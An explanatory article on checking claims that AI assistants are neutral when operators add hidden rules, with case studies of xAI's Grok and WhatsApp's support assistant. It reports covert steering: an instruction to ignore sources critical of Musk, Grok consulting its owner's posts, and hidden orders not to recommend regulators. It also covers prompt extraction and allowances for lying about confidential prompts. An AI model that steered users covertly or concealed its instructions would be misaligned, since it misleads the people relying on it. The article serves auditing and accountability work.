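# Verifying claims of neutrality when AI systems carry hidden business rules

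## How hidden rules enter an AI product, and what a claim of neutrality promises

Many shopping assistants, customer-service chats and general-purpose chatbots run on large language models, programs that generate text using patterns learned from large amounts of writing. The company that sells such a product usually adds rules that users do not see. Most of these rules are routine, such as keeping to the subject of cooking, answering briefly or avoiding medical advice. But a company can also use them to promote a favoured brand or keep out criticism of itself while advertising the product as unbiased, objective or independent. Checking such a claim requires finding out which rules the product runs under, then determining whether any of them contradicts what the company promised.

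A model developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the model. An operator builds a product on it and sets its instructions, and a user asks the product questions. One company can be both the model developer and the operator, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. Anthropic uses "operators" for companies that build on its API (the interface through which other software sends text to a model and gets text back). OpenAI calls such companies "developers", and academic papers often call them "deployers".

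### From question to answer

Suppose an operator advertises a loan-comparison assistant as "unbiased" but instructs the model to prefer Lender A when offers are close. The advertisement doesn't mention this instruction. A user wants to borrow $10,000 over five years. Lender A charges 8.1% a year and Lender B charges 7.9%, which makes B about $57 cheaper over the term. The assistant recommends Lender A and gives a sensible-sounding reason, such as its flexible repayment terms.

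The operator put this rule in its written instructions, but the rule could have entered the product in other ways. During training, the model developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what text it produces, and a habit in the weights needs no instruction at run time. The developer may also add its own written instructions when the question arrives. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. Next come system rules, which only OpenAI can set, then the operator's instructions, then the user's, and last a set of guidelines that give way to context. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority.

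The operator's system prompt is text that its software places before the user's message in every conversation. Many products also search a database or the web and paste the documents they find into the model's input. The loan assistant needs this step because rates change and the model's weights can't contain today's rates. By default, OpenAI gives instructions in these documents no authority. This does little to protect against a slanted selection of documents, since a model can hardly recommend an offer that isn't in its input.

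After the model produces a response, software can block it, alter it, or choose among several candidates before the user sees anything. *Understanding What Shapes an AI Model's Responses*, an explainer from the French telecoms company Orange, lists this moderation and re-ranking among the last steps. A similar filter can stop a question before it reaches the model. Because filters are separate code, even a complete copy of the system prompt would not reveal them. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that its published rules describe the model, while the product also includes memory, monitoring and policy enforcement.

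| Where the rule sits | What it could look like in the loan assistant | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training examples that reward praise of Lender A | The model developer, through its training records; the weights contain no readable rule |
| Model developer's run-time instructions | A line ahead of the operator's prompt | The model developer |
| Operator's system prompt | "When offers are close, prefer Lender A" | The operator, and the model developer if it hosts the model |
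| Retrieved documents | A table of rates without Lender B's cheapest loan | The operator and its data supplier |
| Filter | Code that replaces answers recommending Lender B | Whichever company runs the filter |

### Who can see the rules

Operators cannot always see all the instructions a model receives. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reported a simple test of OpenAI's GPT-5. He asked the model for the current date through the API, with no system prompt of his own, and it correctly answered 15 August 2025. OpenAI had fixed the model's weights before that date, so something must have supplied the date along with his question. When he added the system prompt "speak french", the model gave the date again, in French, so his instruction had been added to the hidden one without replacing it.

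The rest of the hidden text is less certain. Another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted a version that set the default level of detail to 3 on a scale from 1 to 10, unless the operator or user asked for a different length. Willison could not confirm it, though he found a similar text among earlier leaks from ChatGPT, and he got an answer of about 3 when he asked GPT-5 for its setting. Nothing in this version would worry a borrower. The date test still matters, because it means that an operator can publish every word it wrote without publishing everything the model received. OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that operators "may not be aware of the existence or contents of the system messages".

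*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes the wider pattern, in which each organisation in the supply chain sees only the instructions it added itself. If the answers start to favour one side, an operator cannot tell whether the cause is its own prompt, text from further up the chain, or a combination of the two.

Users see the least of these hidden rules, and asking the product is a poor way to learn about them. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI directed its models not to hint at hidden messages that the user may not know about. It also ranked the possible responses to a question that touches on confidential instructions, from best to worst: refusing, misleading by omission, lying outright, and revealing the confidential text. OpenAI allows the lie only to protect instructions that somebody explicitly marked as confidential, but an operator can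 do that in a sentence. In one of OpenAI's examples, an operator wants to conceal that its bot, Fred, runs on GPT-4, and the correct reply to a user who asks is that Fred isn't sure.

Prompts also change quickly, since editing text takes seconds, far less time than retraining a model. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) note in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that xAI added and removed instructions about political neutrality for its chatbot Grok within a single week. A finding about a product's rules therefore describes them only as they were on a particular date.

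### Why the place of an instruction matters

The experiments in *Position is Power* suggest that testing a suspected rule by typing it into the chat box can mislead. Neumann and colleagues gave six commercial models a description of the user, using 50 descriptors such as "socialist", "Christian" and "Black", which they based on the categories that EU data-protection law protects most strictly. The description appeared in the system prompt ("You are talking to...") in one condition and in the user's message ("I am...") in another. Each model then wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups, and a separate program scored how negative each text was.

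The measure captures how much the description of a group depends on who is listening. If s<sub>ij</sub> is the negativity of the text about group j for audience i, the spread for that group is

B<sub>j</sub> = max<sub>i</sub> s<sub>ij</sub> − min<sub>i</sub> s<sub>ij</sub>

The researchers averaged this spread over all groups and subtracted the user-message average from the system-prompt average. A positive gap means that the model adapted its descriptions to the audience more when the information came through the system prompt. For each company's larger model, the gap was 0.335 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 0.197 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 0.127 (GPT-4o). It was lower for the smaller models, at 0.227 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.062 for Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B and close to zero (−0.003) for GPT-4o-mini. For example, when the system prompt identified the audience as socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists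 as defenders of an exploitative status quo, and when it identified the audience as nationalist, the model described them as people without the courage to stand up for their country. When the same identities came in the user's message, the two descriptions of centrists were nearly interchangeable.

In a second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, including one about organ transplants. In five of the six models, an explicit identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the no-identity baseline than one in the user's message did. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the exception. When the prompt only hinted at the identity through tastes and habits, the user's message had the greater effect in the larger models.

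The comparison is less clean than the paper's title suggests, because the two conditions differ in wording as well as in place. The system-prompt version included an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", which the user's version lacked, and part of the gap may come from that extra sentence. The models also date from 2024, so the figures may not hold for current products. Whatever the exact figures, a rule that seems harmless in the chat box may still tilt the answers when it is in the system prompt, so an auditor has to test it where the operator put it. The results also mean that an operator can introduce a slant unintentionally by telling the model who its customers are.

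### Four claims under one word

"Neutral" and "unbiased" can stand for at least four different promises, and evidence that sinks one of them may leave the others afloat.

The narrowest claim of neutrality is that payment does not affect the answers. OpenAI made a similar promise in January 2026, when it announced that it would label advertisements in ChatGPT and keep them separate from the responses, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). The claim is false if money changes what a product recommends, how prominently it does so, or what it leaves out. To prove that, an investigator would want a contract and the instruction or ranking code that carries it out. Answers alone can reveal a tilt toward a brand, but the tilt may come from the training data rather than payment. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative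 design in chatbots, gives both origins for what it calls "brand favoritism".

Users can't easily notice paid steering on their own. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which the researchers had secretly designated a fifth of the titles as sponsored. When an ordinary search engine gave sponsored titles better placement, 22.4% of participants picked one, compared with 61.2% when a conversational agent promoted them. When the researchers instructed the model to conceal its intent, participants' accuracy in detecting the promotion fell below 10%.

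Political even-handedness is harder to define, because people disagree about what balance requires. OpenAI asks its models to describe significant views fairly and to give each one space in proportion to its acceptance and evidential support, so giving two positions unequal space does not in itself violate that standard. An instruction to take one side would be much better evidence of a violation, as would unequal treatment of mirror-image requests, such as writing an essay for one party's tax plan but refusing to write one for the other's. A single lopsided answer proves little, because a model's wording varies between attempts.

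A wrong answer does not by itself disprove a claim of accuracy, because all language models make mistakes and a company that advertises accuracy has not promised perfection unless it said so. The law firm Spencer Fane reads a 2026 proposal from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, to mean that ordinary errors are not deceptive but that overstating how rarely a system errs could be. A measured error rate well above the advertised one would therefore contradict the claim, as would a rule that makes the product give a worse answer than it could. According to National Law Review's *FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (2026), the FTC believes that advertising accurate or objective output may lead a reasonable consumer to expect an honest attempt within the system's technical limits.

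Independence from the owner's interests covers the products, reputation and politics of the companies behind the assistant, whether or not any money changes hands. Grok for a time carried an instruction to ignore sources critical of its owner, which directly contradicts such independence. In less blatant cases, an auditor can compare how the product handles criticism of its owner with how it handles criticism of a rival. OpenAI counts a refusal to criticise OpenAI as a fault in its models, and bars them from pursuing the company's revenue as a goal of their own. In its example, a user short of money asks about upgrading to a paid plan, and a good answer mentions that the free plan may be enough. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, a commentary on the document in which Anthropic describes how its model Claude should behave,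 raises the less obvious question of whether Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic would colour its answers to researchers who examine the company critically, or to users who compare Claude with its competitors.

The loan assistant shows that one of these claims can be false while another is true. The line about Lender A contradicts "unbiased" on any ordinary reading, but it does not prove that Lender A pays the operator. If the operator had advertised only that no lender pays for placement, the prompt would be grounds for suspicion, and proof would have to come from a contract or financial records. If Lender A owned the operator, the claim about payment might be literally true while any claim of independence was false. In all these cases, every interest rate the assistant quotes could be correct.

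### When an undisclosed rule breaks a promise

Many hidden rules don't contradict anything the product tells its users. OpenAI gives the example of a recipe app whose assistant steers back to cooking when a user asks for sports news. In another of its examples, the assistant for an invented store, Acme, is instructed not to bring up other stores and to turn questions about them toward Acme's own goods. People who open a chat on a shop's website don't expect a survey of the market. There are also good reasons to keep a prompt private. In *AISPA*, a proposal for auditing system prompts, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) accept that secrecy protects a product against people who craft messages to subvert it, and that it guards the operator's design work. Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people and found overwhelming support for transparency about system prompts. That is a good argument for disclosure,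 but an operator who says nothing about the rules isn't lying just because customers want to see them.

OpenAI lets operators do much more than keep the model on topic. An operator may instruct it to argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may never learn that the operator has switched off the default of objectivity. OpenAI relies on its usage policies to catch deceptive uses. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, a trade-press summary of an earlier version of the Model Spec, operators may set content preferences and specialised roles, but they may not pretend that the AI is neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose in its own consumer products. It encourages operators to follow the same principle but does not require it.

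US consumer law also looks at the rule and the claim together. The FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) contains a three-part test:

1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead.
2. It is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct regarding the product.

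The agency wrote, "Not all omissions are deceptive, even if providing the information would benefit consumers." Whether a company had to disclose something depends on what it claimed and what buyers would expect. Acme's assistant passes this test because it carries Acme's own name. If the same prompt ran behind a website that calls itself an independent shopping adviser, not disclosing it would start to mislead buyers. The FTC used the same test for AI in its 2026 proposal, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*.

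In the loan example, the first part of the test is fairly easy to satisfy once someone has the prompt. "Unbiased" is an express claim, and the line about Lender A makes it false. The FTC asks whether a claim is likely to mislead, so it need not find a borrower who was actually misled. A disclosure deep in the terms of service might not protect the operator either, because the agency judges the overall impression and holds that fine print may not correct a misleading headline.

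The operator could argue that "unbiased" is puffery, an exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, like "the friendliest loan assistant on earth." That argument looks weak for a comparison service, since impartial comparison is what the service offers. The FTC has also been unreceptive to similar arguments. For example, it refused to treat "electronic miracle" as puffery in advertising for a television antenna.

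A claim of neutrality can be material even if the hidden rule operates only when two offers are close and the borrower loses perhaps $57 over five years. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it finds injury wherever consumers would have chosen differently without the deception. The rule's only effect is to change which of two near-equal offers the borrower chooses. The small loss is therefore not a defence, though it might well affect whether an agency with limited staff brings the case.

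A borrower who has just read the operator's advertisement calling the assistant unbiased has little reason to look for bias. This weakens the operator's possible defense that the borrower could easily have found out, though the defense has some merit. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports experiments on twelve models in which a user request of about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) removed the slant toward sponsored products in every model, except for harmful sponsored products. A borrower who asked for all the offers side by side might have seen that Lender B was cheaper. The FTC also considers whether the missing information is available elsewhere.

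## Grok's instruction to ignore critical sources, and the prompts xAI then published

Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceX Super Intelligence, makes the chatbot Grok. People use Grok through its website and apps, or by tagging @grok on X, the social network Musk also owns. xAI both develops and operates the model, so it controls the weights and the instructions. Musk presents Grok as an alternative to rivals he considers "woke". Around the release of Grok 3 in February 2025, he was calling it a "maximally truth-seeking AI" (Nolan, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, 2025). He has also said that Grok is committed to "political neutrality" (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*).

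Within a week of its release, Grok 3 carried an instruction to discard sources because of what they concluded about its owner. A "maximally truth-seeking" product can't do that, even on a loose reading of the phrase. A lawyer for xAI might call the phrase puffery, since no customer can measure how hard a chatbot seeks the truth. "Political neutrality" is a more definite claim.

### The February 2025 instruction

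Soon after the release, users on X found that Grok 3 named Musk as the platform's biggest spreader of misinformation. On 23 February, a user who writes about AI and law under the name Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of the model's prompt. VentureBeat reported that it included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". In a post reproduced by MacRumors (2025), Walls said the line was in the part of the prompt that returns search results. The line could also be seen without extracting the prompt, because Grok 3 had a setting that displayed its chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. According to a Business Insider report quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, the instruction appeared there in response to a question about who spread the most disinformation on X.

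The match between the extracted prompt and the visible reasoning was already good evidence of the instruction before xAI confirmed it. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder and the head of engineering, acknowledged the instruction the same day and called it "obviously not in line with our values". He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI added the line without asking anyone, that Musk had no part in it, and that xAI removed it as soon as users complained. Outsiders could check only the removal, because only xAI's internal records could show who wrote the line and why. When Nolan put the same questions to Grok, it answered that Musk "amplifies disinformation", and MacRumors also found Grok mentioning Musk and Trump again.

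Babuschkin treated the episode as a success for openness. In a post that later disappeared from X, quoted in Willison's notes on xAI (2026), he wrote, "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason", because users should see what xAI asks of Grok. But The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) pointed out that the prompt itself contained an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin replied that this only stopped Grok from including the prompt in answers by accident. xAI wasn't yet publishing the prompt, so the discovery still depended on somebody asking at the right moment.

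By 13 April the answers had changed again. When The Decoder asked who spread the most misinformation on X, Grok 2 and Grok 3 both replied that the largest source was hard to identify, and rephrasing the question made no difference. xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected further training or an adjustment to the model's output probabilities. One journalist's screenshots aren't enough to establish the cause, and different search results could have had a similar effect. xAI's denial was also hard to check, because the prompt had no public history at that point.

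### An unauthorised change, and a promise to publish

On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers. It did this, for example, in response to a picture of a dog and a question about a baseball player's performance. Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, documented the pattern first, and Gizmodo and CNBC confirmed it, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

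The replies were public, so the behaviour was never in doubt. Jennifer Golbeck, a professor at the University of Maryland, argued in Euronews (2025) that the answer appeared whatever people asked, so somebody must have hard-coded it and mistakenly made it appear too often. That mistake exposed the rule. If the rule had affected only questions about South Africa, each answer would have looked like an ordinary, if slanted, reply, and a user would have needed an earlier answer for comparison.

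Grok's own explanations are weaker evidence. It told several users that its creators had instructed it to treat the genocide as real, and Fortune (2025) reported a reply in which it said it had been directed to "accept the narrative". The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci obtained what purported to be the temporary system prompt. A chatbot can invent an account of its instructions, especially if the question suggests one. Several similar accounts would normally make invention less likely, but Grok searched X when composing replies, so it may have repeated explanations that users had already posted.

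xAI's statement on the evening of 15 May settled part of the matter. As Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* quotes it, somebody had altered the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May in a way that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company gave neither the wording nor a name. Gizmodo suspected Musk. The day before, he had shared a video of roadside crosses that supposedly stood for murdered white farmers, and Grok had corrected the claim when users asked about it, explaining that the crosses commemorated farmers of any race. Gizmodo conceded that it had no proof of his involvement, and that employees might have acted to please him.

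The instruction may also have affected Grok's answers on another subject. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, suggesting that "mainstream" sources might have manipulated it for political reasons. The Decoder wrote that this could be a side effect, because the altered prompt reportedly called for scepticism towards mainstream narratives in general. By 21 May, Grok was answering questions on both subjects from mainstream academic sources.

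xAI promised stricter review of prompt changes, a monitoring team on duty around the clock, and publication of its system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. GitHub keeps a dated record of each change, called a commit, with the old and new text side by side. The public would be able to comment on "every prompt change that we make to Grok", according to the statement in IT-Online. When somebody asked for similar openness about the other ways of steering a model, such as training, Babuschkin answered, "Good point".

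### Antisemitic posts and a prompt missing from the repository

In June, Grok said that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) notes that this was accurate. Musk accused the chatbot of "parroting legacy media" and promised a change. On 6 July, xAI updated the published prompt. One new line told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and that it need not repeat this to the user. Another said that answers "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if Grok could substantiate them well.

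Because xAI had published the lines, users could compare Grok's answers from before and after they were added. Fortune (2025) reported on 8 July that users saw a shift to the right. In one reply, Grok had called the election of more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Also on 8 July, Grok began praising Hitler on X and calling itself "MechaHitler".

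Willison's best guess on 10 July was that the two new lines in the published prompt were the root of the problem. The programmer Ian Bicking thought this was too credulous, because a small prompt edit would not push other companies' models into Nazism. If he was right, part of the cause lay in Grok's weights.

On 12 July, xAI blamed a different text. It said an update to code "upstream" of the bot had revived old instructions and was live for 16 hours. The instructions told Grok to match the tone of the posts around it and described it as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison noted that this last phrase appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI's promise to show every change had therefore failed in less than two months. Anyone who relied on the repository would have blamed the wrong lines, or at best found only part of the cause. Outsiders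 couldn't confirm the new explanation either, because they had only xAI's word for when the old instructions ran and what else the update contained.

Willison attributed the gap to employees having to copy new prompts into the repository by hand, and he urged xAI to automate this step so that it happened whenever a new prompt went live. Automation would prevent an oversight like this one, but a company could still leave out a prompt on purpose.

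### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the antisemitic posts. Within two days, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before giving its own. The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and allowed it one word. According to Gizmodo, his video shows the caption "Considering Elon Musk's views", after which Grok consulted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages and answered "Israel". Howard found that less sensitive questions did not trigger the search.

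Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt. His copy of the trace includes a search of X limited to posts from Musk's account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. But in another user's session, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed the question from "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran five general searches, exceeded the one-word limit and produced a long comparison of both sides' arguments.

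The traces are strong evidence that the searches took place, because they list the queries and the pages returned. They are weaker evidence of why the model ran them. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes a line of reasoning in which "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered", but a model's written reasoning may not accurately describe what produced its answer.

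Willison found no instruction to look for Musk's opinions in Grok's system prompt or the instructions for its search tool, both of which Grok readily repeated. Neither mentioned Musk, and the prompt called for sources representing all parties on controversial questions. He guessed that the model had linked its identity as Grok to xAI, which built it, and then to Musk, who owned xAI, so a request for its opinion led it to look for his. He thought the behaviour was probably unintended.

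Four days later, xAI gave much the same explanation. It published a new prompt line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The difference between "you" and "one" fits this account. That difference would also fit an unpublished rule that applied only to requests for Grok's own opinion, or a habit that xAI had deliberately trained into the weights. The extracted prompt makes an unpublished rule less likely but can't rule out deliberate training.

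A user who asked for Grok's view got an answer that the model had first checked against its owner's posts. That would undermine a claim of independence even if nobody at xAI wanted it to happen. An investigator who only searched the prompt for a prohibited instruction would have found no problem.

A different kind of favouritism appeared in November 2025, when users found Grok ranking Musk above LeBron James for "holistic fitness" and among history's greatest minds. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to provoke a bad answer. He had a point, because many of the questions were absurd and people were competing for the funniest result. Asking the same questions about another celebrity would show whether Grok flattered anyone on request or favoured its owner.

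### What outsiders could do with the published prompts

New York Times reporters used the repository to test how xAI's changes to the system prompt affected Grok's answers. They put 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through the API, with the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. If the model and the question stay the same, a consistent difference in the answers must come from the prompt. Without the old prompts, the reporters could only have compared answers that people happened to have saved.

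According to FlowingData (2025), a site about data visualisation, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions by 11 July, particularly on questions about government and the economy. About a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. An auditor could not have predicted this split by reading the instructions, so auditors who obtain a prompt still have to test how it changes the answers.

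The reporters also tried "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses, which gave more neutral answers, according to The Decoder. It serves as a reference model, a copy without the suspected rule, and the comparison suggests that xAI's instructions caused much of the slant. It doesn't prove that the bot on X behaved in exactly the same way, because that bot also reads posts on X, and during those 16 hours in July it ran on text that the reporters could not have taken from the repository.

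xAI could reply that it was correcting an earlier tilt. An early test by the researcher David Rozado had placed Grok to the left of centre, and Musk promised at the time to move it closer to neutral. A shift to the right is therefore not enough to disprove political neutrality, and the starting point matters as well. The timing is harder to defend, because The Decoder reports that some of the changes directly followed Musk's complaints about particular answers. The February instruction has no such defence, since it told Grok to ignore sources for what they concluded about two named men, one of them its owner.

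*Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on auditing models for ideological bias, uses the Grok 4 prompt as a neutral baseline in an experiment with real system prompts. Under the prompt, Grok may ignore a format the user imposes on a subjective political question and pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". Researchers can use the baseline to measure how far another prompt shifts the answers, but this can't establish that the baseline itself is balanced, and neither can the word "non-partisan" in the prompt.

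This kind of comparison can't detect changes to the model itself. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared 250 conversations that Grok 3 had about abortion in February 2026 with 250 that Grok 4.3 had in July. The simulated users had five political identities, with 50 conversations per identity in each set. With users who presented themselves as strongly liberal, Grok took a position in 23% of its replies in February and 29% in July, and the average score of those replies on the study's stance scale fell from 9.24 to 4.41. With moderately liberal users, the average score was 5.05 both times, but the share of replies that took a position fell from 29% to 15%.

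These figures are based on few answers, 34 and 44 for the strongly liberal users. The February conversations came from an archive rather than a planned comparison, and a single AI judge scored both sets. Even so, if a change of that size between versions came from the model's weights, it would not appear in a repository of chat prompts.

Still, nothing on GitHub ties a published file to the text that xAI's servers load. Proving that link would require a signed record from the system that ran the prompt. Outsiders can extract a prompt from the live product and compare it with the published copy, and a match is somewhat reassuring. But a chatbot with web access can repeat the published copy even if it is running on a different prompt. In July 2025 a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the version in xAI's $300-a-month plan, would not reveal its prompt. Another user then got it to produce one,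 which suggested that the refusal was only a display fault. Willison pointed out that Heavy might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search and repeated that.

### The repository in 2026

xAI describes the repository as holding prompts for "our Grok chat assistant" and the @grok bot on X. A listing on a directory of open-source projects, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, adds templates for summarising deep searches and for a feature called Grok Explain. Neither description mentions the animated companions, the voice products or the version for the US government. Some of the missing text has come out by other routes. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website revealed the instructions for several characters, one of which was supposed to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. A user who picks a conspiracy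 theorist from a menu can expect something of the sort, so this instruction is much less troubling for a claim of neutrality than the February one.

The repository may have lost importance. In April 2026, Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products. He had followed xAI's repository closely the year before, so he may have concluded that it was out of date, but he did not say why he left xAI out. Since the start of that month, xAI has released four numbered versions of Grok, most recently Grok 4.7 in September. Anyone using a published prompt as evidence about a current version should therefore first check the date of the prompt's last commit against the version's release date.

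xAI published more about one newer product, its coding tool Grok Build. In July 2026, after users discovered that the tool had been uploading their files to the company's storage, xAI released its entire code. Willison found the main system prompt there, along with a prompt for the subagents, the helper programs to which the tool hands parts of a task. Only the subagents' prompt forbids revealing its contents to the user. The release came as a single commit, so outsiders can't see what earlier versions contained. It does offer something that the chat repository lacks, because users can build the tool from the published code and know which prompt it sends from their own computers. If they use xAI's model, the company could still add text on its servers.

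### Official inquiries

Governments have so far responded mainly to what Grok posted. In July 2025, a Turkish court ordered access to Grok blocked and 50 posts removed after Grok insulted President Erdoğan and others. Poland's minister of digital affairs said he would ask the European Union to investigate xAI under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, after Grok produced obscene attacks on the prime minister. France announced an investigation into possible Holocaust denial, which is a crime there.

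A court does not need to see the prompt to decide whether a post insults a president or denies the Holocaust. It would usually need more evidence to decide whether xAI broke a promise of neutrality, since a slanted answer can come from an instruction, the training data or the posts Grok retrieved. An authority with the power to demand documents could ask for the exact wording of the May 2025 change and the account that made it, which xAI did not give in its public statement.

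## WhatsApp's support assistant and the instructions left in its help pages

Grok's users looked for a hidden instruction after noticing strange answers. In October 2026 a company called Redact found hidden instructions for another assistant without seeing any of its answers. That assistant handles customer support for WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. Redact's founder, Dan Saltman (2026), described the find on 19 October in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, and WIRED reported it the same day. Redact sells software that deletes people's old posts, messages and data in bulk, so it has a commercial interest in stories about how hard it is to leave a platform.

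### The hidden blocks

On 8 October, Redact noticed that the source code of a WhatsApp help page contained text that browsers did not display. It then read all 545 pages linked from the help centre and counted 102 such blocks of text on 80 of them, or about one page in seven. *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the blocks sat near a page element named "HelpContentGalaxyLLMInclude", in which LLM stands for large language model.

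Most of the blocks were harmless. They cleared up words that people confuse, described paid plans or directed questions to the right page. One forbade the assistant to suggest entering a false age, which protected children, or at least honest age checks.

Users can delete a WhatsApp account only from inside the app, on their main phone, with a working number. For people who have lost the phone or the number, WhatsApp explained in a visible note on the account-deletion page that it deletes a deactivated account after 30 days and an inactive one after 120 days, or 365 days in the US. The hidden text beneath repeated these periods and added three orders. The first was "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." The other two barred the assistant from suggesting that WhatsApp could delete the account manually and from recommending a different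 phone with an active number.

Another set of instructions, on the page about reporting and blocking, applied once a user mentioned a lawyer, a lawsuit or a court. From then on, the assistant was told not to cite WhatsApp's terms or privacy policy, discuss the company's liability or debate legal issues. It was also told not to refer to privacy laws such as the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, "including when a user raises them directly". It was to refer users with legal questions to a qualified professional.

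The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) describes two more blocks of this kind. On the page about deactivating an account, WhatsApp told the assistant that waiting was "the ONLY correct answer" for someone who had lost their number. On the page about blocking and reporting, it told the assistant to say that WhatsApp handles reports internally, and to give no further steps or timeframes.

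### What WhatsApp says in its privacy policy

In its European privacy policy, effective 2 July 2026, WhatsApp (2026) tells users that they may complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator under the GDPR, or to "any other competent data protection supervisory authority". It also says they have a right to erase their information.

The Hacker News slightly overstates the conflict when it writes that WhatsApp's policy on regulators is the opposite of the hidden text. A company can acknowledge a right without recommending that anyone use it, and WhatsApp did not instruct the assistant to deny that the right exists. The conflict is sharper once a user has mentioned a lawyer. Suppose a customer in Spain writes, "My lawyer says I can complain about you under the GDPR. Is that true?" The answer in WhatsApp's policy is yes, but WhatsApp had instructed the assistant not to discuss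 the GDPR or cite the policy.

The gap is narrower on deletion, because a right to erasure doesn't oblige WhatsApp to delete an account just because someone claims to own it. Saltman's summary that a locked-out person could only "wait up to a year" also fits American users better than European ones. A European who relies on inactivity waits 120 days, and WhatsApp can then take up to 90 more to erase the data, for a total of up to about seven months.

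None of this breaks an explicit promise of neutrality. The policy does not describe the support assistant as unbiased or independent, and people who write to a company's help desk expect to hear the company's side. WhatsApp told WIRED that the assistant is meant to give users "the best advice" about the service, but only after the instructions were found, so no earlier user could have relied on that statement.

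A complaint about deception would have to concern an omission that misled users about something important to them. The instruction about "the ONLY correct answer" comes closest to meeting that standard. If the assistant calls waiting the only correct answer, it tells a European user that there is nothing else to try, which goes further than suggesting they wait and leaving something out.

An auditor can establish this kind of conflict more easily than political bias, because nobody has to define balance. The auditor needs the private instruction, the public document and proof that both applied at the same time, since public documents change too. Duong (2026) reports in *WhatsApp collects more data from customer support and the official chatbot* that Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks the terms of online services, logged a change to WhatsApp's privacy policy in March 2026. The dates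 are simple in this case because the July policy was in force when Redact found the blocks.

### Instructions inside retrieved documents

The documents that an assistant retrieves, such as the loan assistant's table of rates, can contain instructions as well as facts. WhatsApp has not explained how its assistant reads the help pages, but the label in the code suggests a common design. In that design, when a user asks about deleting an account, software finds the relevant help article and passes it to the model together with the block written for the model. An employee who maintains the article can add a rule beside it without changing the system prompt.

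If the assistant works like this, someone could extract its complete system prompt and still miss the rule about regulators, because the rule would enter the model's input only when a question led the assistant to retrieve the deletion page. To find the rule, an outside auditor would have to ask about a lost phone, and a general question about privacy might not be enough.

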